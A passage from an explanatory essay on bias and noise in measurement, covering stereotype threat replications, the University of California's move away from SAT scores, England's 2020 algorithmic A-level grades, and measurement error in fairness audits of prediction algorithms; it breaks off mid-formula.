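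The Dutch result alone does not rule out an effect of 0.18, the edge of its interval. The test was also noisy, with an estimated reliability of 0.59, and noise makes any effect look smaller when expressed in standard deviations of the scores. Averaging the two replications, weighted by their precision, gives −0.03 with an interval from about −0.13 to 0.06. So these two ways of creating threat probably have little or no effect on women's mathematics scores.

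Mary Murphy, a psychologist who has studied stereotype threat for more than 20 years, defends the theory in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She argues that the feeling of threat is real whether or not it lowers scores, and that it would be expected to lower them only on very difficult, high-stakes tests. She also thinks stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened since the 1990s. She cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effects on women have declined over time but those on Black people have not.

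The appeal to high stakes is hard to reconcile with other evidence. *Unjustified generalization* cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Shewach, Sackett and Quint in which effects were smaller the more an experiment resembled real high-stakes testing. Dolan (2019), in *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat*, reported that the meta-analysis's estimates ranged from "negligible to small". *Unjustified generalization* also argues that even a real laboratory effect cannot by itself explain gaps on actual tests. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the 2026 replication, asks defenders of the theory to specify in advance when threat should impair performance. Otherwise, they can explain any failed replication by saying that the conditions were wrong.

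The evidence on race is less settled, although Walton and Spencer's claim matters most there. Alston, Darity and colleagues found no effect at a historically Black university, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a white man. Students there may feel less threat than Black students at mostly white colleges, so this result may not hold at those colleges. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005* describes a much larger experiment, planned for 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites, with several ways of raising and lowering threat. The network reported in *Using crowdfunding to finish the largest stereotype threat project* that it had recruited 1,025 students by October 2022. A comment on Inzlicht's website quotes a December 2024 update that the team was working on its final analyses. Until the results appear, a model of Black students' scores should allow for a bias from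 threat without assuming the 0.18.

### Separate terms for bias and noise

The marking experiments suggest a good deal of noise and, usually, a smaller bias. In the earlier example of a class, essay quality and marker noise both have standard deviations of 10 marks, so the marks have a standard deviation of about 14. In that class, Hanna and Linden's penalty would be about half a mark to one mark, and that of Ramachandran and colleagues about four. For a pupil with a single essay, the choice of marker will usually affect the mark more than the name on the script.

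This helps explain why bias is hard to detect. If each teacher marks one copy of the same script, an experimenter would need almost 1,600 teachers per name for an 80% chance of detecting a one-mark penalty.

Averaging changes the balance, because it reduces noise and leaves bias alone. Suppose groups A and B write equally good essays, markers take one mark off everyone in B, and a school sets its cut-off so that it selects 10% of A. The normal model gives these results:

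| Marks used | Selected from A | Selected from B | Share of A's truly best tenth selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named mark | 10% | 8.8% | 47% |
| Average of 25 named marks | 10% | 8.4% | 86% |
| One anonymous mark | 10% | 10% | 47% |

With 25 independent markings, the school finds far more of its best writers but selects slightly fewer pupils from B, because the same penalty is now larger relative to the spread of the averages. Hiding the names removes the penalty, assuming the name was its only cause, but the school still misses more than half of its best writers. If a model combined the two errors into one accuracy figure, the school could not use that figure to decide whether to hire more markers or hide the names.

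## What happened when universities stopped using test scores

A university that stops using a test loses the information in the scores along with their errors, relies more on grades, which have errors of their own, and attracts people who would not have applied if a test were required. The University of California (UC), which has nine undergraduate campuses, stopped considering SAT and ACT scores for students entering from autumn 2021. Under this "test-free" policy, admissions officers may not look at scores, whereas "test-optional" colleges let applicants decide whether to send them.

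### The 2020 task force

UC's faculty senate appointed an 18-member task force in 2019 to study the tests. The task force found that test scores predicted first-year grades at UC better than school grades did, and predicted graduation and return for a second year about as well (UC Academic Senate, 2020). The variance explained by test scores had risen since 2007 while the variance explained by school grades had fallen, though the total never exceeded 26%. The task force attributed part of the change to grade inflation, and found that Californian schools differed greatly in how strictly they graded.

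This is evidence about noise, but range restriction probably makes school grades look noisier than they are. *Standardized College Entrance Exams* (2020), the UC Office of the President's summary for the regents, who govern UC, notes that admitted students' school grades had also become more alike.

Test scores explained more of the variance in college grades and graduation among low-income, first-generation and under-represented minority students than among others. Such results show how precisely scores predict outcomes within a group, but not whether the test is fair to that group, as people sometimes assume, because a biased test can still rank the group's members well.

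Latino, African-American and Native American students, whom UC counts as under-represented, made up about 59% of California's high-school graduates but 37% of the Californians UC admitted in 2019. The task force attributed roughly three quarters of this gap to factors before admission, most importantly students not completing the required school courses with a C or better. Admissions decisions accounted for the remaining quarter, and test scores accounted for an unknown part of that quarter.

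The task force found that UC admitted less advantaged applicants at higher rates than other applicants with the same score, because UC's readers judged scores in light of the opportunities at each applicant's school. Task force members had expected the large gaps in scores to produce large gaps in admission rates. Kelley's formula would adjust scores in the opposite direction to the readers, towards the lower average of the applicant's group. The readers' practice makes sense if the scores are biased against less advantaged applicants, or if θ is defined as what those applicants would have achieved under fair conditions.

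The task force did not know how many students with low scores had never applied, and it asked for data on individual test questions so that UC could check them for bias. It recommended keeping the SAT and ACT until UC had developed its own test.

### The critics and the regents

Three UC professors objected before the regents voted. They called SAT scores "proxies for opportunity" and argued that UC should give them less weight (Kurlaender, Reber and Rothstein, 2020, *UC Regents Should Consider All Evidence and Options*).

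One of the task force's strongest arguments for the tests was that 22,613 students were guaranteed admission to UC under an index that combined grades and scores, but did not rank high enough in their own schools to qualify on grades alone. About a quarter were from under-represented minorities, and 47% were low-income or first-generation college students. UC seemed to have used the tests to identify able students it would have missed by looking only at grades. Sarah Reber replied that the guarantee applied only to campuses with space, which in practice meant Merced, and that few students enrolled that way. The figure therefore does not show how many students got into a campus they wanted because of a test.

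Michal Kurlaender proposed using Smarter Balanced, the tests California already gives its public-school pupils, in admissions. In a study she co-wrote, it predicted success at college about as well as the SAT. It might preserve most of the information in test scores while reducing the problems of access and coaching, because pupils take it at school and it covers what the state expects schools to teach. The task force thought it would predict less well once admission depended on it. Kurlaender expected it to predict better, because pupils would try harder. Nobody could settle this without using the test for admissions.

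The phrase "proxies for opportunity" has some statistical support. The UC Office of the President's *Admission Outcomes and First- and Second-Year Performance of Freshman Cohorts* (2025) cites an earlier finding that ethnicity, parents' education and family income together explained 43% of the variance in SAT scores in 2016, compared with 11% for school grades. These figures suggest that some of the SAT's predictive power may come from students' backgrounds. If poorer students have lower scores, and doing more paid work also lowers their college grades, the scores will predict grades partly because both are related to family income. The figures do not measure bias in the scores, because unequal schooling could lower θ itself.

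In May 2020 the regents voted unanimously to suspend the SAT and ACT, overruling the faculty senate. According to the UC Academic Senate's *2026-2027 Policies and Partnerships Roadmap for First-Year Undergraduate Admissions* (2026), UC was to modify or create a test by 2024 and eliminate the SAT and ACT if it could not. In January 2021 a working group concluded that UC could not produce a test in time, and in September a faculty group rejected Smarter Balanced as an alternative.

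Applications rose by 19% in the first year, from 171,708 to 204,079. This is the best evidence that the tests had been a barrier to access, although the Office of the President notes that other selective institutions that dropped their requirements during the pandemic also saw increases. The shares of Black and Latino students among those admitted rose only slightly, in line with earlier trends. This small change fits the task force's finding that UC's readers were already compensating for differences in scores.

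### Good grades and weak mathematics at San Diego

The most widely discussed evidence of harm came from one campus. In UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025), a group of faculty and administrators reported that about one in eight new students had mathematics skills below high-school level. About one in twelve were below middle-school level. (The first version gave one in eight for the middle-school figure, and the group corrected it later that month.)

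These students had taken the required courses and earned good grades. Of those below middle-school level in 2024, 94% had gone beyond the minimum requirement in mathematics, and 42% had taken precalculus or calculus. More than a quarter of the students in Math 2, the lowest course, had a perfect 4.0 average in school mathematics. Across all the students placed, the correlation between school mathematics grades and placement was only about 0.25.

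That correlation comes from students San Diego had already selected, largely on their grades, so it would probably be higher among all applicants. Still, if θ is readiness for college mathematics, a 4.0 is a large overestimate for a student who needs to be taught middle-school mathematics. If lenient grading is more common in poor schools, the error is a score bias in favour of their pupils, who may then end up in courses they cannot follow.

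The working group proposed a "Math Index" that would predict each applicant's placement from courses, grades and the high school attended. This is shrinkage with the school as the group. An A would count for less if earlier students with an A from the same school had done badly in placement. The index should predict better than grades alone, but an applicant from such a school who has mastered algebra would get a lower prediction because of those earlier students' results.

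Test scores might have identified many of these students. The mathematics department had found for more than two decades that the SAT mathematics score was the best single predictor of placement, according to a passage quoted in *Why Can't College Students Do Middle School Math?*. This finding is slightly circular, because San Diego uses SAT scores to place students who have them. That practice also complicates comparisons over time, because if fewer students take the SAT now that UC ignores it, the university must place more students using its own exam.

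The UCSD Department of Mathematics published seven years of placements in *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses*. Math 3B, which covers high-school mathematics, has existed only since 2024. The last column shows students from schools where more than 75% of pupils are poor, learning English or in foster care.

| Autumn | Math 2 | Math 2 or 3B | Any course below calculus | From high-need schools |
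|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 14.4% | 17.3% |
| 2020 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 13.9% | 12.6% |
| 2021 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 20.2% | 11.9% |
| 2022 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| 2023 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| 2024 | 7.2% | 12.5% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| 2025 | 8.5% | 11.8% | 16.5% | 19.9% |

The share of students in Math 2 rose by two percentage points in 2021, the first year without test scores. The share from high-need schools fell slightly that year, so recruitment from those schools cannot explain the increase, though the pandemic could. In 2022, the share in Math 2 rose by another three and a half points, a gain of 199 students, while the number of students from high-need schools doubled from 894 to 1,790. Recruitment alone would account for all 199 if about 22% of the additional students from high-need schools needed the course.

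The table also shows that preparation became more uneven. Between 2020 and 2022, the share in Math 2 rose from 0.5% to 6.0%, and the share below calculus rose from 13.9% to 28.3%. If preparation followed a normal curve in both years and placement standards did not change, average preparation fell by about 0.2 standard deviations and its spread grew by about half. This estimate is rough because a normal curve may fit badly so far from the average. But the change looks more like the arrival of a much less prepared group than a small decline for everyone.

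Other UC campuses also stopped using test scores in 2021, and their students went through the same pandemic. When San Diego surveyed the mathematics departments at those campuses, they reported that the number of students unable to start in precalculus had doubled or tripled in five years. San Diego's increase was much larger, so something particular to San Diego must explain the difference. The obvious candidate is its unusually heavy recruitment from high-need schools. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the increase at the other campuses was due to dropping the tests.

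### The calculator dispute

An article from Just Equations, an organization concerned with mathematics and college opportunity, suggested another explanation for the surge in remedial students. San Diego discouraged calculators in its placement exam until 2023 and banned them in 2024, and the article argued that the ban might be largely responsible. If so, the surge would mostly reflect a change in the exam rather than a change in the students.

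The department replied that the largest increase came between 2020 and 2022, when neither the calculator policy nor its placement practices changed. It also pointed out that the share of students placed below calculus fell in the year of the calculator ban. If the ban had made the exam much harder, that share should have risen. The department thinks the exam's questions are too conceptual for a calculator to help much.

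This reply seems convincing about calculators, but according to the same reply, San Diego changed the measurement in another way. In autumn 2023, 34% of the students in Math 3C, a precalculus course, failed. The department therefore created Math 3B and raised the standard for entering Math 3C. Many students who would previously have started in precalculus started in Math 3B instead, and the combined share in Math 2 and 3B rose from 7.0% to 12.5%.

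News reports often used that jump. *Amid rise in first-year students unprepared for college math* (Burke, 2026) reported that the number of students in San Diego's lowest mathematics courses increased from 490 to 916 in 2024, but the first number covers one course and the second covers two. The working group's claim that the number of students below high-school level grew nearly thirtyfold between 2020 and 2025 has the same problem. The comparison from 2020 to 2022, when the share of students in Math 2 grew twelvefold, is more reliable.

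The new standard may well be better than the old one. The failure rate in Math 3B was between 37% and 51% in its first three terms and fell to 15% after the department adjusted the placements again, so earlier counts of unprepared students may have been too low. In *Gazing at vs. Bridging the Math Preparation Gap*, Just Equations itself now describes the declines in preparation as real and mentions the pandemic, social media and shortages of qualified mathematics teachers among the causes.

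### Retention and grades across the system

People who want UC to remain test-free point to its overall results. The task force had warned in 2020 that dropping the tests could reduce retention and first-year grades. Neither happened, as Zinshteyn (2026) explains in *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions*. Average first-year grades have risen since 2021. The UC Office of the President's *Report on Retention and Graduation Rates* (2026) puts first-year retention at a record 93% and the four-year graduation rate at 74%, up from 68% in 2018.

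So far, the graduation figures provide little evidence about the policy. Students who graduated in four years between 2018 and 2024 had entered by 2020, when UC still used test scores, so most of the improvement came before the change could affect it. Retention is more relevant, but UC also expanded advising, redesigned introductory courses and changed its policies for students in academic difficulty. The Office of the President gives these measures much of the credit. If they worked, retention could have risen even though students arrived less well prepared.

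Mathematics results are less encouraging. Average first-year grades were 0.2 points lower for 2021 entrants than for 2020 entrants in mathematics and statistics, and 0.1 points lower in other courses. Bendell (2026) reports in *UC students are increasingly failing introductory math courses* that the number of first-year students failing introductory mathematics has doubled in five years. These results are compatible with record retention, because a student can fail calculus, change to a subject that doesn't require it and graduate on time. They matter more if UC is selecting students to become engineers than if it is selecting students to graduate in any subject.

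School grades also became better predictors of college grades. Together with the campus attended, they explained 15.4% of the variance in first-year college grades for the 2020 entrants and 19.7% for the 2021 entrants. This could be the effect, described earlier, of selecting on several things at once, because fewer of the students admitted with mediocre school grades now had high test scores to make up for them. It does not necessarily mean that schools had started to grade more accurately.

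The San Diego group fears that admitting students with weak preparation sets them up for failure. From 2017 to 2023, about 24% of students who had started in Math 2 got a D, failed or withdrew in the first course of the easier calculus sequence, compared with 15% of those who had started in Math 3C. But the economist Zachary Bleemer, interviewed in Chalkbeat's *What the internet backlash over remedial math at UC San Diego misses* (2025), says that such students gain nothing from being pushed into a less selective university. The failure rates can't be used to test his claim, because they compare these students with better-prepared classmates, not with how they would have done elsewhere.

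### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The change in an average outcome, such as first-year grades, is roughly a sum of four parts:

change in outcome = effect of dropping the test + change in school preparation + change in recruitment + change in college teaching and grading.

Comparing students who entered in 2020 with those who entered in 2021 shows only the combined effect of the admissions policy, the pandemic's disruption of their schooling, and more lenient grading in schools. The share of UC applicants with a school average above 4.0 (possible because honours courses earn extra points) rose from 41% in 2018 to 54% in 2023. The Office of the President acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the pandemic from those of the admissions policy. Its researchers think weaker school preparation may explain more of the fall in mathematics grades, because California's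 state tests showed larger pandemic losses in mathematics than in English.

Estimated models can simulate admissions with and without a test for the same applicants. Emilio Borghesan's model treats students' knowledge as a latent factor, much like θ here, and Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria use another model to study diversity and merit. The effects of the pandemic are the same in both simulated scenarios, but the results depend on how well the model describes applicants and colleges.

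A much cruder calculation gives the size of effect to expect at UC. School grades and campus explained about 15% of the variance in first-year grades in 2020. Suppose adding test scores would raise this to 26%, the most the task force found. UC admitted 69% of its applicants that year. By the formula of Gaebler and colleagues, a university that admitted this share purely on predicted grades would lose about 0.06 standard deviations in average first-year grades by dropping the test. If grades have a standard deviation of half a point, that is 0.03 grade points. A campus that admitted a tenth of its applicants would lose about 0.1 grade points.

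These figures may be too low because range restriction weakens the correlations, or too high because UC never admitted students purely on predicted grades and gave school grades more weight than scores. Either way, the expected loss across the system is smaller than the changes in grades that the pandemic and new grading policies could produce, so stable averages do not show that dropping the test was harmless. An effect of this size, spread evenly over all students, also could not produce anything close to a twelvefold increase in the number of students in Math 2.

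UC could learn more from the Smarter Balanced tests, which most of its Californian students took in eleventh grade both before and after 2021. Researchers could check whether UC now admits more applicants with low Smarter Balanced mathematics scores than it did from similar applicant pools before. That would measure the change in selection separately from the fall in preparation. They could also compare the mathematics placements of students with the same Smarter Balanced score in different years. If later students were placed lower, a change in the placement system would be one possible reason.

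### The faculty letters and the new review

In spring 2026, five Berkeley professors, four of them mathematicians, wrote an open letter asking UC to require SAT or ACT mathematics scores from applicants to science and engineering subjects. More than 400 professors in the humanities and social sciences signed a second letter asking for verbal scores too, according to *UC faculty push to restore SAT, ACT requirements amid math crisis* (Samson, 2026). By October, about 3,000 current and former professors had signed one of the letters.

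Their experience is good evidence that many students arrive with weak skills, but it does not identify the cause. The demand for mathematics scores in particular subjects is easier to defend than a general requirement, because θ is then defined as readiness for courses that depend on algebra, and the SAT tests that readiness directly. The UC Student Association opposes bringing the tests back. In a letter to the regents, described in CapRadio's *A new review of the SAT at University of California is coming* (2026), it points out that diversity increased after 2020 without a fall in graduation rates.

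After some confusion in July over whether the faculty senate had abandoned its review, the senate set a faster timetable. A report on standardized testing is due by 12 February 2027, and the regents should receive recommendations by June (Palazoglu, *Statement from UC Academic Senate Chair Ahmet Palazoglu on BOARS undergraduate admissions*). Applicants for autumn 2027 will not need test scores, and only the regents can change the policy.

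### Applicants who withhold good scores

The 2020 task force considered a compromise, making the tests optional, and did not recommend it. Optional testing removes the barrier for people who cannot take a test, but everyone else has to guess how a college will read their scores.

In *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants from Disadvantaged Backgrounds*, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) studied these guesses at one elite college. They found that high-achieving applicants from less advantaged backgrounds reported their scores too rarely. Reporting would have raised such an applicant's chance of admission from 2.9% to 10.2%.

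An applicant might easily withhold a score that would have helped her. Suppose she scored 1420 and sees that most students at the college scored above 1500. She withholds her score, not knowing that the college would compare it with the much lower scores usual at her school. The college then has to estimate her ability from the rest of her application and from what it knows about similar applicants who withhold their scores. If their average score is 1250, it may treat her as if she had scored 1250. This is the extreme case of shrinkage, in which her own score has no influence on the estimate. It can happen even if the test is unbiased, and even though she has already overcome the barrier of taking it.

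The two percentages do not show what would happen if every such applicant reported a score, because some of them would then be competing with each other for the same number of places. Applicants also chose whether to report, and those who did may have had other strengths that the researchers could not fully account for. The gain from reporting probably also depends on the college. An applicant to UC Merced, which has room for students whom other campuses reject, would have much less to lose by withholding a 1420.

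## England's calculated exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government closed schools because of the pandemic and cancelled that summer's exams. These included A levels, which students take at 18 and which English universities mainly rely on for admissions. The education secretary said that each student should get the grade they would most likely have achieved, and that the spread of grades should be similar to earlier years.

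So Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, had to estimate X, not θ. Nobody can predict the noise in an exam grade, so even someone who knew every student's θ would have got many grades wrong.

### How the exam boards calculated a grade

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method, which the exam boards applied to 718,276 A-level entries. A-level grades run from A* down to E, and U is a fail.

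Teachers first submitted a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual wanted the rankings because people compare two students more reliably than they judge one student against an abstract standard. In earlier research, teachers' estimates correlated with actual grades at 0.76 to 0.85, but only about half the estimates were exactly right. About a third were too high and a sixth too low.

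The exam boards then looked up the school's results in the subject over the past three years. Let c_k be the share of those students who got grade k or higher. To allow for a stronger or weaker class this year, the boards used results from GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. They divided students nationally into tenths by average GCSE result and worked out how often each tenth got each A-level grade. This told them what share of the school's past students (p_k) and of this year's students (q_k) would get grade k or higher if the school were typical. The prediction for this year was

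P_k = c_k + r(q_k − p_k),

where r is the share of students with GCSE records, in the past or the current group, whichever is lower.

Next, the boards assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, matching P_k as closely as possible. Finally, they placed all students on an artificial mark scale and shifted the national grade boundaries to keep each subject's results close to a national prediction. This could move students near a boundary up or down a grade.

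The teachers' grades don't appear in the formula. Ofqual used them only where a school had few students in a subject, because a handful of past results is a poor basis for a prediction. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of students this year and the number in the past results. Ofqual used the teachers' grades alone if this mean was below 5, ignored them if it was above 15, and gave them gradually less weight in between. If a school had classes of the same size every year, the harmonic mean was one and a half times the class size, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades alone in classes of up to three and ignored them in classes of ten or more.

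### An invented class

Suppose a school enters 12 students for an A level every year. In the past three years nobody got higher than a B. An average class had two Bs, three Cs, four Ds, two Es and one U.

This year's students resemble the earlier ones, who were all in the sixth tenth nationally for GCSE results, except for Leila, who is in the top tenth. Her teachers rank her first and give her an A*. They expect everyone to pass. In the national table that Ofqual uses as an illustration, 36.1% of the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.2% of the sixth tenth. Having Leila in the class therefore raises its predicted number of A*s by 0.36. The other grades work the same way:

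| Number of students | A* | A or above | B or above | C or above | D or above | E or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average past class | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Adjustment for GCSE results | +0.36 | +0.75 | +0.78 | +0.53 | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| Prediction | 0.36 | 0.75 | 2.78 | 5.53 | 9.21 | 11.04 |
| Grades given out | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

Leila gets the only A. The prediction of 0.36 A*s rounds down to zero, so she can't get an A* unless the final adjustment moves the national boundary by more than a third of a grade. She would have got an A* if another student with equally good GCSE results had joined the class, because the prediction would then have been 0.72, which rounds up to one.

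Now suppose Leila's GCSE results were similar to her classmates' and she had improved greatly since. The adjustment disappears, the top two students get Bs, and Leila gets a grade two below her teachers' estimate. In both versions, the student ranked last fails, however well prepared, because about one student a year failed in the past.

### The case against the teachers' grades

The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to about 65%. Ofqual interviewed more than 50 school staff, and nearly all said they had judged what students could achieve without allowing for some students having a bad day.

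Even unbiased teachers would have had trouble producing the usual distribution of grades. Suppose ten students each have a 60% chance of a B and a 40% chance of a C. Each student's most likely grade is a B, so an unbiased teacher submits ten Bs, although about four of the students would have got a C. The education secretary had asked for both the most likely grade for each student and a national distribution similar to that of earlier years, and these aims conflict. To get a realistic distribution, someone has to give four of the students a C without knowing which four would have got one.

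Schools also used different methods to decide grades. Some gave teachers the school's past results as a starting point, some adjusted the grades afterwards, and some did neither. The same work might therefore have earned a B at a cautious school and an A at a generous one. I find it hard to see how a university could have compared such grades fairly, and this seems the strongest part of Ofqual's case.

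That case supports reducing the weight given to teachers' grades, but not necessarily to zero. Ofqual considered a formula that would have given them a weight of 6 / (n + 6), where n is the harmonic mean. In Leila's class n is 18, so the weight is a quarter. The predicted number of A*s becomes 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.52, which is just enough for her to get an A*. Ofqual rejected the formula because teachers' generosity would still have affected the results of fairly large classes.

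It also decided not to adjust for schools that were improving. In GCSE data, only 0.8% of schools had results that rose by more than the national change in both 2015 and 2016. Extending past trends would therefore have made predictions unreliable for most schools, but without an adjustment, students at schools that really were improving got grades based on their schools' earlier results.

### Lowered grades and small classes

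The calculated grade matched the teachers' grade for 58.7% of A-level entries and was higher for 2.2%. It was lower for 39.1%, or about 281,000 entries, and about 3.5% of all entries fell by two grades or more. Calculated grades were A or above for 27.6% of entries, compared with 37.7% for teachers' grades. Many of the reductions probably corrected overestimates, so the 39.1% does not measure how often students got a lower grade than they would have earned in an exam.

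The exception for small classes helped some schools more than others. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent (fee-paying) schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges. The changes the year before had ranged only from −1.9 to +0.8 points, though Ofqual likened the 2020 variation to that of a typical year. Small classes are a likely reason for the larger rise at independent schools. In Latin, 72% of schools had few enough students for the teachers' grades to stand, and the share of students with an A or above was almost 20 points higher than predicted. In mathematics, the figures were 9% and 0.4 points.

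Ofqual had expected this. It could have kept the national totals fixed by lowering grades in larger classes, but that would have penalised students there for generous grading by teachers elsewhere.

### Accuracy compared with ordinary marking

Ofqual tested the method on 2019 data. Excluding schools with fewer than ten students in the subject, the predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. A student can lose a university place over one grade, so the share of exactly correct predictions matters more. Ofqual found that it was similar to the share of students who get the right grade from ordinary marking.

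The figures for ordinary marking come from a check that exam boards run on their examiners. As Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains, senior examiners agree a mark for certain answers, and the boards include these answers in other examiners' work without telling them which ones they are. Ofqual used the differences between the examiners' marks and the agreed marks to estimate how often a student gets the "definitive" grade, the one that the senior examiners' marks would give. The headline figure in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, published by the higher-education think tank HEPI, comes from the 2018 update of this research.

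"Wrong" may be too strong for essay subjects, where two senior examiners could reasonably disagree. The education magazine Tes reported that the probability of getting within one grade of the definitive grade was above 0.95 for every qualification in the study. *Half of English Literature exam papers not given 'correct' grade, Ofqual finds*, by Dickens, reported an earlier finding about single papers. A full qualification combines several, and their errors partly cancel.

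More recent evidence does not change this picture much. In a 2025 reply to a member of parliament, Ofqual still cited its published research and described marking as generally good. Dennis Sherwood, a critic of exam grading, wants Ofqual to publish consistency figures routinely. According to EdCentral's summary of his argument, about 330,000 challenges to grades in 2024 led to almost 75,000 changes. Students and schools mostly challenge grades that look wrong, so these numbers do not measure the error rate for all grades.

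The comparison with marking overstates the 2020 method's accuracy, because the test of the method assumed that schools' rankings were correct. In effect, it ranked the 2019 students by the same exam results it was predicting. Real rankings contain errors, and teachers' estimates probably correlate less closely with results within one class than across the country, because classmates differ less in ability.

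The two kinds of error also affect different students. Marking errors in different subjects are largely independent, so they partly cancel across a student's three A levels. If Leila's school has weak past results in all her subjects, her calculated grades may be too low in all three. Her errors cancel only when averaged with those of other students, such as a weak student whose grades may be too high because their school has excellent past results.

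### What the equality analysis could detect

Ofqual compared the calculated grades with the results of 2018 and 2019 by sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, eligibility for free school meals and neighbourhood deprivation. It found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. With GCSE results and other characteristics held constant, students from the least deprived third of neighbourhoods were 0.10 grades ahead of those from the most deprived third in 2019 and 0.04 ahead in 2020. The disadvantage of students eligible for free school meals grew from 0.04 to 0.08 grades. The only change Ofqual considered large enough to matter was that boys lost their 0.11-grade advantage over comparable girls.

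This is reasonable evidence that the method did not widen the gaps between these groups. But a method that carries forward each school's past results also tends to preserve the gaps between groups who attend different schools, including any part of those gaps that came from biased exams. And if poor students get grades that are too low at weak schools and too high at strong ones, the errors can cancel out in the average for poor students. The statistical model also compared students largely with others at the same school, so it was poorly suited to detecting a limit that applied to a whole school.

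In testing, the predictions for A-level biology were less accurate for schools with weaker past results. Ofqual said that this did not indicate advantage or disadvantage, because the estimates were unbiased. That may be true of average grades, but in the earlier models of unequal noise, a selective college can miss more of a group's most able members when the estimates for that group are unbiased but less precise.

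### Shrinkage towards a school's past

Kelley's formula also moves estimates towards a group average, but it still uses the student's own score, so an exceptional score produces an exceptional estimate. Leila's work after her GCSEs could affect her grade only through her place in the class ranking, and she was already first. She could take an exam in the autumn, but the result would probably come too late for a university place that year.

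National totals can be stable without fixing each school's share of grades. Exam boards fix no such shares in ordinary years, although they also use statistical predictions when they set grade boundaries. Ofqual (2026) describes the normal system as having no quota and no cap on top grades. In a normal year, Leila's exam script could show that she was the first student at her school to deserve an A*. The 2020 method had no such evidence, and it treated the absence of past A*s as a reason to give her an A, even though the school had never had a student like her.

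The national average error is therefore a poor guide to whether the method was fair to Leila. If students like her are rare, a model can underestimate all of them and still be the most accurate one available. An analyst could check for this by measuring errors separately for students who differ most from their school's past results, provided the test data include exam results that the model did not use.

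Students received their A-level results on 13 August 2020. The decision to award the teachers' grades instead came four days later, after widespread protests, according to the withdrawal notice in Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Under the final rule, each student got the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). This restored all 281,000 lowered grades and brought the share of grades at A or above to at least 37.7%, compared with about 25% in 2019. Leila would have got her A*, but students with cautious teachers now had to compete with students whose teachers had assumed they would have a good day in the exam.

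## Measurement models in algorithms and fairness audits

Ofqual wrote the formula for the 2020 grades itself, but most prediction algorithms learn their formulas from past cases. Each case has inputs, such as test scores, and a label, which is the outcome the algorithm learns to predict. Both can be poor measures of what the decision-maker cares about. A college that trained an algorithm to predict first-year grades from SAT scores would have noisy inputs, because the SAT measures ability imperfectly. It would also have biased labels if lecturers marked one group too harshly.

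With enough cases, random noise in a label such as college grades averages out, but bias does not. Noise in the inputs does not average out either, even if it is purely random and equally large for everyone.

### Noise in the inputs

Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, study a case that should be easy for an algorithm. It has unlimited data and correct labels, the outcome depends on θ in the same way in both groups, and the noise in the scores is the same for everyone. The outcome is α + βθ, and the algorithm fits a straight line to predict it from X. If the algorithm does not know anyone's group, then

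difference between the groups' average errors = (1 − ρ_all) × β × gap in mean θ,

where ρ_all is the reliability of the scores in the two groups combined. If the algorithm does know the group, its average error is zero in both, but

difference between predictions for people with the same θ = (1 − ρ) × β × gap in mean θ,

where ρ is the reliability within a group.

Suppose the groups with means of 1000 and 1100 and a reliability of 0.8 are equally large, and the algorithm predicts θ itself. The group-blind algorithm then overestimates θ by about 9 points on average for the lower-scoring group and underestimates it by about 9 points for the other. The group-aware algorithm avoids both errors, but among people with the same θ, its predictions average 20 points lower for those from the lower-scoring group. A designer can choose between these differences but cannot remove both without better scores.

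A regression line fitted without group membership fits the larger group better, so squared errors tend to be larger in the smaller group. Khani and Liang added artificial noise to the records of 20,798 law students, 86% of them white. When the algorithm could not use race, the racial gap in squared error grew with the noise. The gap between men and women did not grow, because their grades and scores had similar distributions.

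Group-aware predictions also take longer to adjust when the groups change. Suppose the two groups become equal in θ, and the college retrains its algorithm each year on all its past data. The group-blind algorithm treats the groups equally immediately. The group-aware algorithm's predictions still reflect the old gap, and Khani and Liang calculate that the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of old data. After four new cohorts, about 4 of the original 20 points would remain.

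### Errors in the label

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists some common proxy labels, which are recorded outcomes that stand in for what people want to predict. Algorithms predict re-arrest in place of reoffending, supervisors' reviews in place of job performance, and the cost of medical care in place of medical need. The decision may also change the label, as when a treatment programme raises a patient's costs while improving her health.

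In the best-known case, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 on a commercial algorithm that used predicted health care costs to help decide which patients to refer for extra care. It predicted costs without racial bias, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues recommended a better label, such as the number of chronic conditions a patient has.

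Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, object that the new label may be biased as well. They propose using several proxies together. Let θ be how ill a patient is this year, let x stand for last year's medical records, and let G be 1 for white patients and 0 for Black patients. Their model has two parts:

θ = βx + κG + error

Y_j = ν_j + λ_j θ + δ_j G + noise_j.

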